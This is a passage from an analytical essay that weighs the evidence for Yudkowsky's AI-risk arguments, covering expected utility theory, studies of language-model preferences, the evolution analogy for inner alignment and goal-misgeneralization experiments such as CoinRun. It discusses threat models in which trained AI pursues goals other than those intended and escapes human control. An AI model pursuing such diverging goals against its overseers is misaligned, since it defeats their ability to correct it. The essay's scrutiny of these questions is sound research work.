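| Humans pull ahead quickly | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 in favour |
| Humans pull ahead slowly | 1% | 10% | 10 to 1 against |

Mowshowitz is right that if a slow history would have been evidence against a general tendency, a fast one must be evidence for it. The witch-trial judges broke this rule. But the evidence need not be equally strong in both directions. With these numbers, someone who started at 50% would have dropped to 9% after a slow history, and rises only to 52% after the fast one.

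The weak point is the 90%, which may be too high. Pope worked out why culture made the jump likely when he already knew that it had happened, so he may have overrated its chances, as Fischhoff's students did with the outcomes they were told. If somebody who didn't know our history would have given the jump a 30% chance without a general tendency, the ratio is 3.3 to 1, and human history is modest evidence for a general tendency. Biologists might be able to test Pope's reasoning on chimpanzees and crows, which also learn from each other. If they could measure how much of what these animals learn survives each generation, they could use his reasoning to predict how fast the animals' skills should improve, and compare the prediction with what happens.

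## Ordinary wanting and the Moon landings: does expected utility theory need new predictions?

Yudkowsky has a theory of how fast minds improve, and he uses expected utility theory to explain how they choose. Under expected utility theory, a coherent agent chooses as if weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky's warnings that advanced AI will end in catastrophe rely heavily on this theory, so when he and Ngo talked in 2021, Ngo asked what it had successfully predicted.

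### Fish from the bay or the reef

A fisherman can go to a bay, where he always catches 4 kilograms, or to a reef, where he catches 10 kilograms half the time and otherwise nothing. The reef gives him more fish on average, 5 kilograms a day. But the first few fish feed his children, and he can only sell the rest cheaply. Suppose that catching nothing is worth 0 to him, 4 kilograms is worth 8, and 10 kilograms is worth 12. These numbers are his utilities, and the theory tells him to multiply each by its probability and add:

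bay: 1 × 8 = 8

reef: ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6

He should go to the bay. The theory does not fix the utilities, so a fisherman with other needs could reasonably choose the reef. It does require one set of utilities to account for all of a fisherman's choices. Suppose that on three days in four a storm sends every boat home empty, wherever it was going. Both totals fall to a quarter of their original values, 2 for the bay and 1.5 for the reef, so he should still choose the bay.

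In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. People who break these conditions can lose out. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, can pay three pennies and end up with the fruit she started with. Yudkowsky thinks the best way to understand the theory is to take a few dozen choices that seem to violate it and work out how to repeatedly take money from whoever makes them.

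Yudkowsky applies expected utility theory far outside economics. He argues that anything that steers events has limited time and energy to divide among conflicting plans, and will waste both unless it somehow gives more weight to outcomes it values and to plans that are likely to work. In his discussion with Ngo, he describes this as putting weights on "paths through time", and he doesn't think an agent has to know it is doing so. Ngo objected that people often don't treat a concept such as honour, or an instinct against killing, as a means to any end. Yudkowsky answered that this was a defect in people's awareness of how they choose, not an exception to the theory.

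### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Ngo began by asking whether expected utility theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it, or whether it had other successes. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. He said that evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions, not evidence in general.

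According to Yudkowsky, expected utility theory makes few new predictions because people had already noticed most of what it predicts. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by natural selection. In his example, an evolutionary psychologist predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction, referring to orgasms. A sceptic called Simplicio objects that this is common sense, not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio has failed to imagine the alternatives. If evolution had not shaped desires, organisms might just as well have wanted things associated with rolling down hills.

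Ngo agreed that most of a powerful theory's predictions won't be new, but pointed out that people have also derived new ones from evolution. Others have misapplied evolutionary psychology, and he thought it very hard to identify them without asking them to predict something. Yudkowsky then offered an advance prediction about AI systems that nobody had yet built. When Ngo asked again for a prediction that had already succeeded, Yudkowsky predicted that people's desires will differ in strength, that they will judge some events likelier than others, and that they will tend to choose actions with a good chance of getting them what they most want. He added that if a regulation stops somebody from making money, that person will look for a way around it.

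Ngo found it very strange that a theory could have such strong implications for future AI and none for anything people could check now. Yudkowsky said that it made the same kind of claim about both. Ngo replied that any theory can do that, and Yudkowsky answered that this was true only when someone derives the predictions incorrectly. For Ngo, the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. People easily overestimate how much the known data favour an elegant theory, and falsifiable predictions seemed to him almost the only reliable protection against this.

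Yudkowsky's main answer was that we have nowhere to look for evidence except the known history of natural selection and humans. Someone who refuses to draw conclusions from that history will still have expectations about AI, but they will come from some other theory that the person hasn't stated. Yudkowsky compared his position to being lost in a forest, where he would try to work out which way was north and walk that way, with less confidence than if he had a map.

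Ngo expected deep theories to explain things in unexpected areas, and thought the absence of such cases was a large warning sign that Yudkowsky was ignoring. Yudkowsky asked what probability theory had ever predicted. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, but this seemed too easy to him. He was right not to claim them, because an engineer who builds a machine to maximise expected utility shows that the mathematics is useful, but not that minds nobody designed that way will also follow it.

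### What would have surprised the theory

Known facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, so Yudkowsky's examples could support expected utility theory. They do if they follow from the theory, rather than merely being describable in its terms, and if a rival theory makes them improbable.

Pleasure in sex does well on the first count, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had not shaped our desires. But it supports a theory about where desires come from, not expected utility theory. An animal could enjoy sex and still choose so inconsistently that it would lose everything it had through a series of trades it was willing to make.

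Expected utility theory implies that people want some things more than others, but so does nearly every other theory of choice. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people take the first option that is good enough, and others have suggested that people rank their needs and attend to them strictly in order. Both theories also imply that a trader will look for a way round a regulation. The likelihood ratio between expected utility theory and either rival is therefore close to 1. Wanting some things more than others is strong evidence only against the idea that people choose at random, which nobody in the discussion held.

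Expected utility theory has implications that its rivals lack, and psychologists have tested them on people. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of the people they asked would take a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80% chance of 4,000. When they cut both probabilities to a quarter of their original values, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No set of utilities fits both majorities, so the exact theory is wrong about these choices. Yudkowsky's version, in which agents weigh outcomes "by default, usually, roughly", can accommodate the result, but only because it rules out much less.

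A defender could also adjust the utilities. Perhaps people regret losing a sure thing, so losing a certain 3,000 is a worse outcome than missing an uncertain 4,000. If a man turns down money for the sake of honour, an observer can add honour to the things he values. Even the woman with the fruit might enjoy swapping. Each of these explanations may be true, but the utilities are then free parameters fitted to the choice they are supposed to explain. Such explanations support the theory when the same utilities, held fixed, also account for choices that nobody used to set them.

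The Moon landings are better evidence than ordinary wanting, because one serious rival theory makes them very improbable. If evolution had given humans only a bundle of habits, each suited to some problem on the savanna, they would never have built a Saturn V rocket. Ngo had suggested that humans pursue goals in new surroundings only because they can reflect on how they pursue them, or because the surroundings are much like the old ones. Yudkowsky replied that the brain is large but the pattern that makes its choices coherent is simple, and simple patterns carry over widely. Apollo is evidence that human planning carries over widely, but not that people plan with consistent utilities. Several hundred thousand people worked on the programme with written budgets, risk calculations and centuries of inherited physics, and they could have succeeded even if their private choices violated expected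 utility theory every day.

No one could have derived the Moon landings from expected utility theory beforehand. The theory implies that an agent who wants to reach the Moon, and believes it can, will put resources into going, but it gives no reason to expect that humans would want to go or that they would succeed.

In a later exchange of comments, Ngo explained that he wanted predictions mainly to distinguish a theory from an evocative metaphor. Money flows and economies can be turbulent, but that doesn't mean fluid dynamics governs them. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking the wrong question. He argued that nobody demands that calculus predict a planet before trusting it as mathematics, and that we should instead ask how we know some real thing is close to the abstraction. This distinction is useful, but Ngo's request still applies in a slightly different form, because an advance prediction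 is one of the best ways to find out how close a real thing is. Yudkowsky is right that people who refuse to use known facts will rely on unstated theories, which they should treat with as much suspicion as his. That is a reason for everyone to be less confident, and Yudkowsky says he has adjusted for it. His real disagreement with Ngo was about how much he should have adjusted.

### A cell that wastes nothing

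John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, answered Ngo's request in a comment on the transcript. He knew of no relevant experiments, so he offered his claims as advance predictions.

Bacteria can often make one substance from another and also reverse the process. Suppose a cell turns substance A into substance B by converting a molecule of ATP, which carries energy, into ADP, and that turning B back into A recovers none of the energy. If ATP is worth 3 and ADP is worth 1, the first reaction is worthwhile only if B is worth at least 2 more than A, and the reverse is worthwhile only if A is worth at least as much as B. No values for A and B satisfy both conditions, so a cell that runs both reactions at once loses energy, just as the woman with the fruit loses pennies. Wentworth predicted that the cell will suppress one of the reactions, depending on which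 substance it has in plenty.

He extended this to the whole network of reactions. At any moment, we should be able to assign values to all the substances so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Probability becomes relevant when an organism stores something, such as fat. The store's value should be a weighted average of what it would be worth in the environments the organism might meet, with consistent weights throughout.

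The prediction can fail only if a biologist decides what the cell needs, for example that ATP is worth more than ADP, before checking whether consistent values exist. Otherwise, anyone could set each substance's value to minus its free energy. By the second law of thermodynamics, a reaction runs on balance only if it lowers free energy, so every reaction that runs would look worthwhile, even in a wasteful bacterium or a rusting nail. Deciding first that ATP is worth more than ADP rules out those values, because they make ATP worth less. Yudkowsky dealt with the same problem in his essay on measuring optimisation by requiring an observer to state an aim in fewer words than it takes to state the facts it explains.

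Biochemists already knew that cells often switch off one of two opposing pathways while the other is running, and that they sometimes run both. Nobody seems to have tested Wentworth's fuller claim, but an older experiment comes close. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson used a model of the metabolism of *Escherichia coli* to calculate the fastest rate at which the bacterium could grow on glycerol. Their bacteria grew more slowly at first, but reached the calculated rate after about 40 days, or 700 generations, of selection for growth. Calculations of this type also yield a value for each substance, much as Wentworth describes. The result is good evidence that selection drives cells towards efficient use of their food. But the cells became efficient on a food to which they were poorly adapted only after hundreds of generations of selection, so they are a poor model for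 a mind that stays efficient in new surroundings.

Wentworth expected exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and he thought that when a cell seemed to waste energy, biologists would usually find a useful function they had not understood. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, worried that this meant no result could count against the theory, since a failed prediction would only show that something interesting was going on. Wentworth replied that expecting a hidden function was itself a prediction, and that if biologists examined an anomaly and found none, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

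Another reader compared this with thermodynamics. No engine that runs on heat can turn more than a certain fraction of it into work:

greatest efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it absorbs into work. If an inventor claims 60%, a physicist will look for a hidden source of energy before doubting the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists are justified in doing this because the law has passed a vast number of quantitative tests, a record that expected utility theory lacks in biology.

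Wentworth's reply is sound in principle, but it needs a limit on the search. Astronomers who trusted Newton could say for decades that they just hadn't found Vulcan yet. To put the theory at risk of refutation, a biologist would have to specify beforehand what kinds of hidden function she will look for, and how long she will look before counting the waste as a failure of the theory.

### Asking language models what they prefer

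Yudkowsky's other prediction was about AI. He expected that if developers trained "a large blob of layers" until it solved many new problems, it would value outcomes by different amounts, judge how likely they were, and roughly multiply value by likelihood when dividing limited resources among conflicting plans. Companies have since built large systems by scaling, a route to progress he admitted having overlooked, and researchers can now test this prediction on them.

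Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave pairs of these to 23 language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and had each model answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then fitted a model in which each event has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

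probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x is 1 unit better than y on average and each has a variance of one half, the formula gives an 84% chance of choosing x.

The formula fitted larger language models better. Random answers would put a quarter of all triples in a circle, like the apples, pears and plums, but the largest models did this with fewer than 1% of triples. Their answers about gambles were also closer than smaller models' to the probability-weighted average of their answers about the prizes, even when the question didn't state the probabilities, as with an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Rankings changed little when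 the team translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or put them inside pages of computer code.

These are real successes for a prediction that Yudkowsky published about three and a half years earlier, but the main rival explanation leads to much the same prediction. Language models learn from human writing, and people broadly agree that curing a child is better than receiving a parrot, so a good imitator of human judgments would give mostly consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had increasingly similar preferences, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. They also had a model answer as various politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. If one system can produce several sets of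 preferences on request, a consistent set of answers may belong to the character it is playing.

Some results fit the imitation theory better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of years until it arrives. It will take $100 now over $150 in a year, because the later reward is worth only $75 to it now. But it will prefer $150 in eleven years to $100 in ten, by $12.50 to $9.10. After ten years it will change its mind, and a trader could charge it for both decisions. Mazeika and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a sign that such models care about the distant future, but it is also a familiar way in which people fail to plan consistently.

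Critics objected that the study had measured consistency in answers to simple questions, which is necessary for maximising utility but far from sufficient. They also noticed that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than the options did. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A", whichever event it labelled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, because averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities predict other answers better. But averaging would remove a simple bias towards one letter equally well, so the improvement isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an indifferent model without such a bias should give each label half the probability.

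### More of a good thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences like these extend to new cases. If a model would choose a new clinic for a town over some fixed alternative, it should also choose a better-equipped clinic over that alternative. They took events from the earlier study and built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an event from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other events, 20 times each. A ladder passed against one of the other events if moving to a better version never made the model less likely to choose it over that event.

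Pass rates across 16 set-ups averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of the same event directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could interpret the ladders correctly. Larger models didn't reliably do better, but letting a model reason before answering helped all three versions of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
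|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is severe. One small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, so even an agent with steady values would often fail if it slipped occasionally. Most of the curves did rise overall, and Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices much better with the true order of the steps than with a shuffled one. These results are compatible with "roughly" weighing outcomes, but the theory doesn't explain where the failures fell. With reasoning switched on, the models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. People disagree most in writing about subjects like religion and personal freedom, so this pattern is roughly what one would expect from systems that reproduce the agreements and disagreements in their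 training data.

Yudkowsky's prediction was about how an AI uses its resources, and answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with that. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore tried rewarding models with outcomes they had said they preferred. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models, and utilities fitted to some of the answers predicted 94.4% of the held-out ones. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

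| What differed between the two entries | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Plea for greater effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as reward or no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred reward made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort improved the work in 25. So the models could do better work than they had been doing, and the judges could detect the improvement. An agent that cared about the rewards and believed in the sponsor should have done that better work without a plea. The models may have cared about the rewards but not believed in the sponsor. But the harmful causes made their work worse, so they did not ignore what the sponsor would pay for. Training against helping with harmful projects could explain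 that result even if the models did not weigh outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere. Their finding matters most for the more alarming results in the earlier study, such as GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is less decisive about AI agents that work for days on a task, because they have to set priorities when dividing their effort.

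Experimenters could test such agents more sharply by adapting Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. They could let an agent spend a fixed amount of computing time on either a safe project with a modest reward or a riskier one with a larger reward, then offer the choice again with both chances of success cut to a quarter of their original values. Under expected utility theory, the agent should make the same choice again. If it mostly imitates people, it should often switch to the riskier project, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did.

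## Human desires and reproductive success: from explaining evolution to forecasting AI

Yudkowsky told Ngo that evolution explains why people enjoy sex, a desire that matches reproductive success, but his best-known argument about AI relies on a mismatch between the two. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever raised an animal's inclusive genetic fitness, its success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction of relatives. A woman who helps her sister raise two extra children does as much for her genes as having one more herself, because she shares on average a quarter of her genes with a niece and half with a daughter. Selection eventually produced minds that can understand inclusive fitness, yet they want sweet food, sex and status, and use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that if engineers train an AI hard towards one goal, they will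 get a mind that pursues others.

### From a footnote to a chapter

Yudkowsky made the comparison early. In a 2007 essay, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, he asked why evolution had built brains that would invent condoms rather than ones that cared only about fitness. He answered that selection has no foresight, and that it could much more easily give our ancestors desires for things that had helped them reproduce than an understanding of reproduction.

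Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Training a neural network is also a search, because it repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve a score. If the trained network itself searches among plans, then the training process and the network are both optimisers, and their objectives may differ.

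In their example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red always earn the same reward. Someone then puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. It may go to a door, or just as skilfully to something red.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe evolution as a search that produced human brains with objectives of their own. In a footnote they call this "an evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Later writers relied on it more heavily. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humans were the only known case of such a search producing general intelligence, and that they had not ended up pursuing fitness. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is called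 "You Don't Get What You Train For". The critical essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the comparison with evolution as Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument that current training methods cannot give an AI the goals its makers intend.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he began his answer with human evolution. The analogy with evolution needs to be more accurate here than if it only illustrated an idea, because it supports a forecast of catastrophe.

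### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, denies that human desires are a failure when judged by reproductive success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he points out that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to 1. If intelligent minds usually stopped reproducing once they could choose their own goals, he thinks we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs or elephants, that died out this way.

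The lack of ruins is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species on Earth became intelligent enough for this to happen to it, so there were no earlier cases that could have failed.

The human population of eight billion is also weak evidence that our desires match what selection favours, because selection doesn't favour large populations as such. A reader, TekhneMakre, replied that a gene spreads if its carriers reproduce more than others do, even if it makes the whole species less numerous. In Hamilton's wasps, for example, selection leads two mothers who share a patch to lay many more sons than would give them the most descendants in total.

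In a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre proposed testing instead whether people could have passed on more of their genes if they had tried. Many could have. Few men are eager to donate sperm, for example, though it is an easy way to have many children. Cannell answered that some people do go to great lengths to reproduce. The American fertility doctor Donald Cline secretly used his own sperm to treat patients, and DNA tests have since linked him to more than 90 children. Cannell also argued that a brain running on 20 watts could not calculate the effect of each action on its genes, so desires for food, sex and company may be the best design available. This explains well why we want these things, but it also implies that we want them instead of fitness.

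Soares makes the same point with thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In one, you are offered a calculating device that would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and choose safe places with plenty of food more reliably. In another, your children could live on as software, without any genes. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept the device and consider the children lost, but most people would do neither. A comment on the essay adds that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists rejected the idea that people make decisions by maximising fitness, and that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced it with a set of specialised desires and skills.

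So people don't aim at fitness, and they regularly give some of it up for other things, but they still reproduce. Women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, slightly more than the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, although South Korea's rate has fallen to between 0.7 and 0.8. If the desire for children is partly heritable, it should become more common over many generations. TekhneMakre expects humans to abandon DNA entirely if they ever can, since some people already hope to. Cannell excludes this because it is a forecast, and he is right that an event that hasn't happened can't be evidence for a theory about what will happen to AI.

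By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution is not an agent and has no wishes. He proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for the narrower claim he had meant, which is true of humans: a process that selects strongly for one thing produces a mind that tries to achieve another.

### Breeding pale moths

Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI and psychology, objects to the premise that evolution selected for fitness at all. He imagines someone breeding moths to be pale. In her stock of 100 moths, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 40% are the dark one. She breeds all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. The moths that breed have 108 pale copies and 52 dark ones, so the pale version's share rises to 67.5%. If each of these moths passes on 100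 copies, each original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each original dark copy leaves 32.5.

These two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. They measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but she is breeding for paleness, not for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true in the wild. England's peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the trees and paler when the air cleared, so selection had no single target.

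On this view, selection gave humans several desires that we still have, including desires for sex, for children and for looking after those children. People have also long limited the size of their families. Among the Ache, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Sotala suggests that people who have few children today are weighing the same desires in much the same way as foragers did. He concludes that an AI trained consistently towards one thing should be more faithful to it than humans are to fitness.

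A breeder who wants pale moths would keep choosing them even if they stopped surviving well, but natural selection would then favour dark ones. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight gives a human example. Someone may be very good at making attractive people laugh, but if he never reproduces, the genes that helped him will not spread. Natural selection favours a trait only while it helps its carriers pass on their genes, so it is reasonable to say that it selects for fitness, as long as this is not taken to mean that evolution has a plan.

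A mind that keeps its old desires may still behave in new ways. People have always feared disease, but this fear led them to eradicate smallpox only in the twentieth century. Sotala accepts the weaker claim that a creature will keep acting on a desire when circumstances change, whatever the desire was originally good for. He rejects the stronger claim that its behaviour will then become almost unrecognisable by the standard of what selection had favoured. Human history supports the weaker claim, but the forecast of catastrophe needs something close to the stronger one.

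### If people had wanted only descendants

The theory that selection produces minds with other goals came partly from the human case. Hubinger and colleagues mention that an earlier name for such minds, "optimization daemons", came out of discussions about humans and evolution. Human desires are therefore not use-novel for this theory because, like the wing lengths from the beetles' twelve islands, they helped to form the idea they now support.

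They also give the theory little support against its rivals, because nobody would have expected early humans to want to spread their genes. Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and no one before him had a clear idea of anything like a gene. Selection can only act on variants that exist, and if no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, none could have wanted fitness more than another. Someone who believes that training usually instils the goal it rewards, provided the learner has a concept of that goal, would therefore also have expected early humans not to want to spread their genes. If this result has a 99% chance under one theory and a 95% chance under the other, the likelihood ratio is 1.04.

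A desire for as many surviving descendants as possible is a fairer test, because our ancestors understood children and grandchildren. In a 2022 study of adults in Michigan, about 22% neither had children nor wanted them, and most of the others presumably wanted far fewer than they could have had. If somebody who knew nothing about human life would have given this finding a 60% chance if the theory of diverging goals were true and a 20% chance if its rival were, the finding favours the theory by 3 to 1. The rival can still explain it, because people find it hard to learn from results that arrive decades later. A child enjoys honey within seconds of eating it but may wait forty years to find out how many grandchildren she will have.

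If humans had cared only about the number of their descendants, that would have counted against the theory of diverging goals, but not against the forecast of catastrophe. Someone worried about AI could still have said that hard training produces minds that pursue only what their trainers measure, and that no measure captures everything people value. Hubinger and colleagues describe both dangers. They call the gap between the measure and what the programmers want the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the measure and the AI's own objective the inner alignment problem. An AI could have either problem, so it is consistent to fear both. But if either history would have led to the same warning, our actual history is evidence mainly about which of the two problems to expect.

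The claim that evolved desires follow cues rather than fitness has better support, which comes from animals that weren't needed to formulate it. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like a female beetle but much larger. Songbirds feed cuckoo chicks bigger than themselves. Animals in many separate lineages make such mistakes when a cue no longer indicates what it used to. However, a beetle can't understand that mating with a bottle won't produce offspring. The argument about AI requires a mind that understands what selection favoured and still wants something else, and humans are the only known example.

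### Genes that build learners

Even a correct explanation of human desires may not apply to machines. Pope argued in 2022 that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It selected genes, which build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain sources of pleasure and pain, and each person then forms values from experience. The human genome holds about six billion bits, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes cannot specify every connection. AI training, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections directly.

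Pope therefore thinks that training an AI resembles a human lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Anyone who knew a person's inborn ways of learning, inborn rewards and upbringing would learn nothing more about her values from the evolutionary history behind them. Human lifetimes also provide more evidence, because billions of people have grown up under different conditions and psychologists can observe them and sometimes run experiments, whereas the human species evolved only once. He guessed that about 60% of our evidence on how an AI's values relate to its training should come from human learning and about 4% from evolution. He later put more weight on experiments with AI.

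People's values usually resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, and Pope doubts that giving her great power would change this. But he also accepts that people don't simply pursue the rewards that shaped them. You would probably not press a button that gave you the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of your family. On Pope's comparison, a trained mind can therefore end up wanting something other than its reward, though such a mind seems much less alien than the argument from evolution suggests.

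He makes a similar reply to Yudkowsky about ice cream, which people love although their ancestors never tasted it. *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that evolution could not select against a liking for something that didn't exist, whereas AI developers can penalise an unwanted desire during training. But they can do this only for desires that show up while they are training and checking the model, and a model may later desire something that, like ice cream for our ancestors, doesn't exist yet.

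*The evolution argument sucks*, a more recent essay, adds that evolution produces a general plan for a body and brain, while a training run produces one particular AI. It would be nearly impossible to write a set of genes that made every adult want some abstract goal regardless of upbringing. Developers would face the same difficulty if they could choose only a network's layout and learning rule, and could not train the network itself. The essay also argues that direct evidence is now a better guide than the analogy. Broad comparisons may have been the best available in 2005, but using them now is like estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars when reports from the front are available.

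Defenders reply that training and natural selection both change a system according to how well it performs, without any check on why it performs well. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir grants that the two processes differ, but says that the differences don't affect the lesson he draws. A comment on *The evolution argument sucks* states the lesson without mentioning evolution. It says that if all we know about a system is that it scored well in training, we cannot tell how it will behave in new situations.

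The agent in the maze shows that this part of the argument is correct. Reaching doors and reaching red things scored equally in every training maze, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the score could not favour either. The outcome depends on which of the two the agent was more likely to learn in the first place. But the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to learn the wrong one. To predict that, we need to know what neural networks learn easily, and genes are a poor guide to it.

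Others have used the same history to make the opposite forecast. Cannell compares evolution with the whole AI industry, in which researchers copy and combine designs that work. He infers that the industry could succeed as well as evolution did, so long as many AIs exist and their errors partly cancel out. He agrees that the comparison fails if a single AI takes over the world. Both forecasts depend on assumptions that the history of human desires cannot establish.

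| Question | Assumption behind the forecast that goals will diverge | Assumption behind the more hopeful view |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter what training changes? | No, because selecting by results leaves the goal open whether it changes genes or networks | Yes, because changing the network itself gives trainers much finer control |
| When does the AI understand the intended goal? | Only after it has acquired other goals, or early but without coming to want it | Early, from human writing, so that training can attach its motives to it |
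| Will new situations separate the intended goal from its stand-ins? | Yes, in ways that trainers did not foresee | Trainers can include enough variety to remove most stand-ins |
| What happens as abilities grow? | New options turn small differences in goals into large ones | Goals stay recognisable, as they would for a dog lover who became powerful |

The human case is most informative about the last two rows, since contraception and ice cream show how new options can let people satisfy their desires without increasing their reproductive success. It is least informative about the second row, because early humans had no description of what evolution was selecting for, while language models have read a great deal about what people want from them.

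### Coins, keys and chests

Engineers can test these assumptions on the systems themselves, and they began with simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Another of their experiments closely resembled the maze with red doors. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it tended to choose the gem.

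A third game resembles the human taste for sugar more closely. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent had learned to collect keys when they were scarce and kept collecting more than it could use.

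Hubinger and colleagues had described this kind of failure in 2019, before these experiments, so the results confirmed an advance prediction. But they don't favour the argument from evolution over ordinary knowledge of machine learning. Researchers already knew that image classifiers could fail to recognise a cow on a beach because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass. Someone who knew about such errors but had no views about evolution could have expected an agent to confuse a coin with the end of a level. Pope could have expected it too, since nothing in the agent's training had distinguished the two.

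Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This supports the hopeful assumption that trainers can remove a stand-in, at least when they know which one to look for.

Training in a game is also easy to repeat, unlike human evolution. In 2023 Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze with the yellow line, and tested them over 10 million times. They concluded that the agents found their target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random numbers used to start it could come to prefer different objects. If minds like ours vary as much as this, the desires of the one species that became intelligent are a single sample from a wide range. That sample could show that goals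 sometimes diverge from what selection favours, but it would provide little evidence of how often or how far they do.

### Passing the test without doing the task

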